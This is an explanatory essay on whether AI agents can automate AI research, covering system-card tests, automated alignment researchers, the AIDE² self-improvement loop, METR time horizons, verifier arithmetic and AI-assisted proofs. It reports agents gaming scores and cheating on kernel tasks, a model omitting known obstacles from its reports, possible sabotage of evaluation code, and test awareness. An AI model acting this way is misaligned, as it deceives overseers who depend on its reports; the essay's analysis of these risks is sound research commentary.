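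OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on 17 November. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI released outside the company. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, a later model than the Sol that trained Luna, stayed below the threshold. The card describes five tests, which Zvi quotes:

| Test | What the model does | What counts as success |
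|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Identifying the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip | Matching a reference program's output in less time |
| NanoGPT | Changes how a small language model trains from scratch | Reaching a set prediction accuracy sooner |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Trains a finished model further, within limits on time and computing power | A better score on a stated task |
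| MLE-Bench Revised | Trains a model on data from a competition | Accurate predictions on hidden examples, ranked against reference solutions |

OpenAI treats the debugging and kernel tests as an initial stage and the other three as a secondary stage. Zvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and thinks it shows how quickly AI can go from "not that helpful" to "very helpful" at a task. He thinks the five tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. Astra and Sol have very similar scores on OpenAI's index of general capability, so that score is a poor guide to whether a model will reach the threshold.

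The tests used for High don't quite match its definition, which concerns how much a model helps researchers. Each test measures what the model can do by itself after someone else has chosen the problem. A model might fail all five alone and still be an excellent assistant to someone who corrected its mistakes, or pass them and be of little use to a researcher who hasn't decided what to measure. OpenAI's survey of what its staff would give up to keep their coding agents was closer to the definition, although it measured opinions.

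### Research that is harder to score

Anthropic has tried agents on a problem closer to ordinary research. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels the training examples for a stronger one, as people may one day have to do for AI more capable than themselves. The strong model may learn to copy the weak model's mistakes, so researchers look for training methods that bring out what it already knows. They measure how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

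share of the gap closed = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model scores 80 with correct labels, and a new method gets it to 65, that method has closed a quarter of the gap.

Anthropic reports in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that two of its researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97%. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings over about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours, so the efforts weren't equal. The result is still striking, because extra hours don't help much unless some of the ideas are good.

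The value of the agents' best method outside the experiment is less clear. It closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on coding problems. When Anthropic tried it at the scale of a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also looked for shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose that answer, which raised the score without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic's researchers had chosen this topic partly because progress on it can be measured by a single number, which is not true of most research questions.

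Kirgis and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome.

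Two cases can't establish a failure rate. The judges had their own answers to compare with, which may have made them hard to please, and NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But the agents' code worked and their research still wasn't good enough, so better programming alone would probably not have changed the judges' minds.

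Anthropic's nine agents lost only the time needed to test a poor idea, because they could tell from its low score that they should try something else. The agents in the NeurIPS cases had no comparable signal that their work was going wrong.

### A loop that rewrites a research agent

An agent can also try to improve its own code, if the quality of a research agent can be scored. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called AIDE² in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, a company that makes research agents.

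AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It writes a program, runs it, sees a score and decides what to try next. Once it has spent a fixed amount of money on its own thinking and on running its programs, it submits one of them. The outer loop then works on the agent:

1. A second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and rewrites the best version so far.
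2. The rewritten agent attempts a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, difficult combinatorial problems, and the design of harnesses for other agents.
3. The system grades its submissions on data that the agent never saw while working, and averages the results.
4. If the average beats the best earlier grade, the rewritten agent becomes the one to edit in the next round. Otherwise, the old one stays.

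Grading on hidden data prevents an easy form of cheating. An agent could try 200 programs and submit the one with the highest visible score, but that program may have been lucky or may exploit a quirk of the visible data, and neither will help much on new data. The agent therefore gets a better grade if it learns to choose programs that also work on new data. The fixed budget prevents a rewritten agent from improving simply by spending more.

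Srikanth and colleagues ran the system for eight days without intervening. It produced 99 rewrites and kept seven. Those seven changed how the agent searched for solutions and how it compressed and managed its context. The best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Choosing the best of many noisy grades would show some apparent progress even if nothing had improved. If all 99 rewrites were only as good as the original and chance typically moved a grade by 0.01, the highest-scoring one would still come out about 0.025 ahead. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent did at least as well as Weco's production agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. On that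 benchmark, both of the rewritten agents they tested found nearly the same improvement to a forecasting model in every run, while the original and production agents each found a comparable one at most once.

They also counted how often the agents cheated on kernel-writing tasks, which the selection tasks didn't include. The cheating rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent. One likely reason for the drop is that tricks that raised the visible score didn't raise the hidden one. An agent that cheats this often still needs a person or another system to check its work.

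Comparing eight days with two years overstates the loop's advantage. Weco's people began with much weaker models and had to discover what a good research agent looks like. AIDE² began with a simplified version of an agent they had already designed, and their finished production agent wrote every revision. People also chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for keeping changes. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash the inner ones throughout, so the gains came entirely from changes to the harness.

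A more important limitation is that the production agent did the editing throughout the main run, while each successful rewrite only became the next version to edit. The strict loop requires an improved agent to take over the editing and do it better. Srikanth and colleagues separately tried having an improved agent do the editing, and it found further improvements. They couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the production agent, because the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much.

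### Testing whether the improver improved

This gap in the evidence is common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies of systems that improve themselves, 90 of which call their own system recursive self-improvement. It distinguishes claims about the final product from claims about the process that made it, and lists the evidence each needs. The last column of the table applies these criteria to AIDE².

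| Claim | Evidence it needs | How often studies provide it | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A gain on tasks that nobody used to select changes, with an independent grader and equal budgets | 60% of the 90 tested on such tasks | Yes, on four benchmarks |
| Gains accumulate | Outside tests of each version kept along the way | Most of those that make the claim | Partly: the later of two versions tested was better on only two benchmarks |
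| The process is repeatable | At least two complete reruns, each with outside tests | 22% of the 90 | Partly: two more runs kept two and four rewrites, judged by the selection grade |
| The improver has become better | Old and new improvers start from the same system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that make the claim | Tried, but the result was unclear |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated comparisons of this kind, with growing gains | No figure | No |

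To compare the skill of two improvers, researchers need to give both the same agent, because progress gets harder as an agent gets better. Suppose an old improver raises an agent's score from 50 to 60, and its successor then raises it from 60 to 65. If the old improver would have managed only two more points from 60, the successor is better despite its smaller gain. Early changes can also make later ones easier, which would make the successor look better than it is.

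A loop's assessment of its own work can also diverge from its actual performance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test didn't change. In another study, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed the task they were for.

Because judgements about what a paper shows can differ, a person independently coded a random sample of the studies. The pattern held, but the rates were lower: 45% of the self-described RSI studies in the sample used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. These figures describe only what researchers reported, and a study that omits a test may still have built a system that would pass it. Researchers may have omitted tests because of the time and work involved, since each repeat of AIDE²'s main run would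 take another eight days and require grading another 99 rewrites. But only four studies made the right comparison, so there is very little published evidence about whether these systems get better at making improvements.

### How success falls with the length of the task

Working alone for a long time is another requirement of strict self-improvement. METR measures this ability with time horizons. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to estimate how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length means the time a person would need, so a model with a horizon of several hours may finish a task that long in minutes.

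The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, while its 80% horizon was about three hours. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, *k* would be about 0.83, and the rest of the curve would follow:

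| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 90% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 32% | 40 hours, a working week |
| 13% | 160 hours, a working month |

The top and bottom rows extend the curve beyond what the data can support, so they are only illustrative. But they show why a horizon of two working days doesn't mean that a company can leave the model unsupervised for two days. If the model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours. The actual 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

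How much this matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, three independent attempts will include a correct answer 87.5% of the time, and a reliable test can pick it out. Without a test, a user can't tell which of the three answers are right. Attempts by the same model are also seldom independent, because it tends to misunderstand a problem in the same way each time.

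Horizons have risen steeply. METR's January 2026 figures were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The most recent values are much less certain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. If there were only five such tasks, for example, one extra success would raise a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve fitted to the results, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. There is good evidence that horizons grew quickly to around two working days, but it can't establish how far the best models have gone since.

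METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI's records suggested. A long research project includes weeks in which no result is clearly right or wrong. If an agent misreads an experiment in the first week, it may spend the next three building on the mistake.

An AI system may also fail to mention that something went wrong. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of reports on its work 22.28% of the time, up from 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra, according to 24-ore's *Testet e pavarura*, an Albanian news report. OpenAI said it was concerned and was investigating the cause. The more capable model is therefore worse in this respect, which matters a great deal to anyone who reads only the final report. The system card also describes how a model could corrupt research by changing evaluation code, producing bad training data or describing an experiment misleadingly,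 any of which might look like ordinary work.

Tests may also become less informative if models can recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Zvi suspects that this lowered its scores on some biology tests, where an outside evaluator found larger gains than OpenAI did. If he is right, the same could happen in tests of AI research, and a low score would no longer be good evidence that a model lacks the skill.

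Agents' unaided performance drops most where nothing reliably catches their mistakes. AIDE² could run alone for eight days even though 92 of its 99 rewrites failed, because the hidden grade filtered them out. The agents in the NeurIPS cases had no such grade, and their mistakes remained until the papers' authors read the results.

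## Whether language models can lead to systems better than themselves

The AIDE² loop improved the software around its models but left the models unchanged. A language model can also contribute to a better system by producing training data for its successor, or by helping researchers design something that isn't a language model. In both cases, the new system would have to be more capable than the model that helped make it.

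### Training on answers that pass a check

In the simplest version of the data route, a model writes many answers to each problem, a verifier rejects the wrong ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce the remaining ones. The improved model then repeats the process on harder problems. This can work because recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions.

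Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 10% of its attempts. If it makes 64 independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.9^64 = 99.9%.

Even if a model usually fails on a single attempt, developers who sample many attempts and check them with a perfect verifier almost always get a correct solution to train on. If training on such solutions raises the model's single-attempt success rate to 40%, the new model is better than the old one, and no person has written an answer.

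The 10% has to be the model's chance of solving each problem, though. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but it solves no more of them in 64 attempts than in one.

The verifier's mistakes matter too. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and 900 are wrong, so it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Only 69% of what it accepts is right. In general,

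share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p)),

where *p* is the model's success rate and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

| Model's success rate | Right answers among those accepted, if f = 5% | If f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, which the model most needs to learn from. Training also reinforces any trick that makes the verifier accept wrong answers, so *f* can rise from one round to the next.

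Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that systems improve more with stronger verifiers. They cite Huang and colleagues' finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Their survey also describes loops that reinforce their own errors and loops whose answers become less varied. The loss of variety is a serious problem for this method, because a model that always tries the same approach gains little from 64 attempts.

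### Whether the training adds ability

Critics object that this process only selects from answers the model could already give, so it makes existing ability more reliable without adding any. One way to test this is to give the original model a very large number of attempts. If it eventually solves everything the trained model can solve, training has only reduced the number of attempts needed.

Experiments in 2025 gave conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning lets a language model solve problems that the original model could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues, found that trained models did better than the originals with one or a few attempts, but worse when both had many. Training had apparently narrowed the range of problems they could solve. *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reported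 that a small model trained for much longer and on more varied problems solved some on which the original failed however many attempts it was allowed. The two results are compatible if short training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and long training extends what it can do. Both come from models far weaker than those of late 2026.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a condition under which a theoretical result by Avestimehr and colleagues supports the critics. If retraining never lets a model produce an output that was impossible for the original model, no number of rounds can lead to a discovery that the original could not have reached. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. The limit matters more if "impossible" includes answers too unlikely ever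 to appear.

But training can change which answers those are. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 56 million attempts, so in practice never. If training on shorter proofs raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the 50-step proof about once in 13 attempts. For problems like this, becoming more reliable at steps the model could already do lets it solve problems it couldn't solve in practice before.

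It remains when a problem needs a step the model never takes. A surprising experimental result or a hint from a person might supply that step. Avestimehr and colleagues include human guidance among the conditions for strong discovery.

### A successor of a different kind

Training a model on its own verified answers produces another language model. Some researchers think that AGI will need a different design, and the argument that language models could still help to build it has this form:

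- AI research consists largely of text, code and mathematics.
- Language models do a growing share of that work.
- Their share can include finding new architectures (the designs of neural networks) and new training methods.
- A language model can therefore help to build a successor of another kind without being an AGI itself.

The conclusion assumes that designers don't need the abilities of the things they design, which is normally true. Aircraft engineers can't fly, and the programmers of Deep Blue couldn't have beaten the world chess champion. Similarly, a language model that can't learn continually could write and test code for a network that can.

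The premise about a growing share is the best supported, since the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026. The premise about new architectures and methods is the most doubtful and also matters most. If it is false, people would have to supply all the important ideas, and language models would only help test those ideas faster.

### Objections from LeCun, Marcus and Bentley

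Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about how the physical world behaves. He favours systems that learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of their actions. If he is right, more training on text will not turn a language model into an AGI. But a team building LeCun's kind of system would still need programs to process video, run the training and analyse the results, and language models can write those programs. His argument therefore does not rule out language models helping to build AGI.

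This objection would threaten the claim that language models can drive AI's self-improvement only if finding the right design required the physical understanding they lack. Some ideas might require it. For example, someone who has watched a toddler learn to stack blocks may think of a training method that nobody would get from reading. But most work on architectures consists of changing code and measuring what happens.

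The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models are too unreliable to trust, because they make confident mistakes that a competent person wouldn't. Their unreliability limits the share of research they can usefully do. Suppose a researcher needs five hours to write a program, or two hours to check one that an agent has written. If half of the agent's programs are right, she spends an average of four hours checking for each correct one, which saves her an hour. If only 30% are right, she spends nearly seven hours and would do better to write the program herself. With an automatic test that takes none of her time, even a 5% success rate may be worthwhile.

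Unreliability is a strong reason to doubt that a language model alone is an AGI, since people expect a competent colleague to get simple things right. But an unreliable model can still help with a task unless checking its work takes more effort than doing the task without it. Marcus himself recommends combining neural networks with software that follows explicit rules, and a language model paired with a proof checker is roughly such a combination.

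Bentley, a sceptic quoted in Live Science, points to training, hardware and real-world testing as obstacles to AI that builds itself. These parts of AI research aren't text, so his objection applies to the premise that most AI research is text. A language model might write the control program for a household robot in an hour, but finding out whether the robot is safe around children could take a year of testing in real homes. The model also can't fix a shortage of chips by writing text.

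This is a good argument against the idea that a language model could produce its successor with no outside help, and against the idea that robotics will progress very fast. But it also applies to successors that people design, so it doesn't show that language models can't contribute. People can build the data centres and run the tests, as they do now.

### New concepts and how to judge them

Cao and Yang question whether language models can find ideas that are really new. They argue that today's systems search within a frame that people supply, which includes the concepts, the permitted kinds of answer and the standard of success. Great advances often change the frame. The concepts of entropy and the gene, for instance, let scientists ask questions they couldn't have put into words before.

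They call the difficulty of inventing such concepts, and keeping them for later use, the vocabulary gap. To define a useful concept, they measure the length of the shortest solution a system can find for each task within a fixed search budget. The length is infinite if it finds none. A new concept has to satisfy

length of the concept + total length of solutions with it < total length of solutions without it,

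and it has to make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable.

A function in a computer program is a simple example. If it takes 60 lines to write and shortens ten programs from 100 lines each to 40, the total falls from 1,000 lines to 460, so the function is worth having. If only one program used it, the total would stay at 100 lines. A concept therefore has to be useful across a family of problems. The two conditions don't work well together as written, because if even one task is unsolvable without the concept, the total without it is infinite, and any concept that makes the total finite passes. The comparison is informative only if it leaves such tasks out.

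The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept before its benefits appear. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials. In harder cases, people can't state the problems that would show the concept's value until they have the concept. A system could try to develop its own standards, but that can go wrong. In Eurisko, an early discovery program that could revise its own rules of thumb, some rules ended up collecting credit without contributing anything.

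Cao and Yang sort AI systems into four levels. A chatbot that answers a request is at the lowest level. AlphaEvolve is at the second because it repeatedly improves its answers, but against a score that people chose. The third level includes systems such as DreamCoder, which turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions, although people still choose the tasks and the standard. A system at the fourth level would decide which problems matter, invent concepts for them and revise its own standards. Cao and Yang find no general AI system that clearly does this.

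The ladder helps separate kinds of discovery, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test where current models belong on it. For example, Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had never seen mathematics would invent the idea of number after looking at five apples and seven chairs. They assert that no current system would, but they report no experiments and themselves call for controlled ones.

If they are right, a language model can't yet become an independent innovator, and they would hesitate to call such a system generally intelligent. It could still help to build one, since people can provide the missing concept or decide which of the model's suggestions to keep. The gaps could also be smaller in AI research than in other sciences, because existing tests can show whether a new idea is useful. Cao and Yang list attention among the concepts that changed what people could think about. Yet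 "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the attention-based design behind modern language models, the Transformer, made its case largely with better scores on existing translation tests. A system that proposed many strange designs and kept those with the best scores might also have found the Transformer, provided it was among the designs proposed.

### A research programme on small language models

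The most direct test of the novelty premise is whether an AI system can find a better way to train language models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that Qiushi Engine, their AI research system at Zhejiang University, found one for BabyLM, a competition to train models on very little text. In the track they entered, a model may learn from at most 10 million words of text and see at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats. The FineWeb-Edu dataset contains roughly 100,000 times as much text as the 10 million words allowed.

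Qiushi Engine began by building a strong model, partly by restating passages in fewer words to make room for other material. It then ran experiments to find out what the model was learning. Suppose a text describes someone moving a key from a drawer to a box. To say later where the key is, a model should look back to the move, but if nearby words reveal the answer, it can predict correctly without learning to look back. In controlled tasks, Qiushi Engine also found that a model could recover its performance on familiar examples and still be unable to apply what it had learned to new ones.

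It used these findings to design another round of training. The new method hid more of the nearby clues but kept the passage with the relevant information, and trained the model only on selected words. It also kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the earlier ones, so that new skills wouldn't damage old ones. Two runs of this method from the same starting model both beat ordinary continued training.

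The first model scored 42.02 overall in the competition and the second scored 42.25, while the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The overall score is the average of nine measures, seven of performance on language tasks and two of how closely a model matches human reading and word learning. About two-thirds of the second model's lead over the best outside entry came from the two human-likeness measures, but almost all of its gain over the first model came from the language tasks.

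This is good evidence that an AI system can do more than tune settings, because Qiushi Engine formed an explanation from one set of experiments and used it to choose the next. It is less clear how new the result is. Hiding words and protecting old abilities are established techniques, so the method looks more like a useful combination than a new kind of training, and Qiushi Engine didn't discover a new architecture. The gain between the two models was only 0.23 points, and both were far too small to show whether the method would help frontier models. "Autonomous" is the team's own description, and people set the problem, the limits on data and the nine measures.

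### New mathematics and its status

Much stronger evidence of novelty has come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

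The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They also confirmed that this statement was correct. Several independent programs then checked the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

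Lean's checker is very different from a language model, so using it to check a model's work isn't circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the checker applies fixed logical rules, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the rest. In the earlier calculation, such a verifier has an *f* very close to zero.

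Even proof checkers needed some work in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner responded by building a checker that has been formally proven correct (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof. He hasn't seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

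AI systems have produced several other major results since September, and outsiders have checked some much more thoroughly than others. The table draws on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026).

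| Claim | Announced by | Status at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, with Claude, 20 November | Certified in Lean; the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided on its $1 million prize |
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when an outside force acts | OpenAI, 8 September | Proof in Lean; the Clay institute called the problem "apparently" settled |
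| They can break down without an outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | No outside check; a data file needed for a key step was missing in November |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | Accepted on 10 November by five physicists whom OpenAI had convened; full written proof unpublished |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in a small space, holds in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof and Lean version public; independent review still to come in late October |
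| The exponential time hypothesis, about the hardness of certain computations, is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof and Lean version public; three computer scientists to lead the review |

A Lean certificate covers only the Lean code. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean version, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result, but Lean didn't check the argument in the written proof.

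Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so the model can't have copied the proof from its training data. This shows that language models can do more than repeat what people have written, but not that they invent concepts. OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would probably have finished the job by the 1990s. On this view, the AI mainly supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour for a plan a person had already begun.

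The Riemann proof could be a stronger case. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains such ideas. Cao and Yang's definition suggests that Claude will have contributed new concepts, as well as a new result, if mathematicians start using definitions from the proof to solve other problems. It may take years to find out whether they do, which is an example of the verifier gap.

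*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In his announcement, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The result shows that a model can go beyond the expert who directs it, which is all that the argument about a successor requires, though it doesn't show that Claude would have picked that approach on its own.

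*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model might prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a serious obstacle to the model becoming an AGI, but a much smaller one to it helping build an AGI, since so much of AI research is mathematics and code.

The two fields differ more in how results are checked. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but researchers have to train models to find out whether a new architecture or training method works, and chance affects the results. If a new method raises a score by 0.2 points, and the standard deviation between otherwise identical runs is 0.3 points, researchers would need about 18 runs with each method, new and old, before the average difference was twice its standard error.
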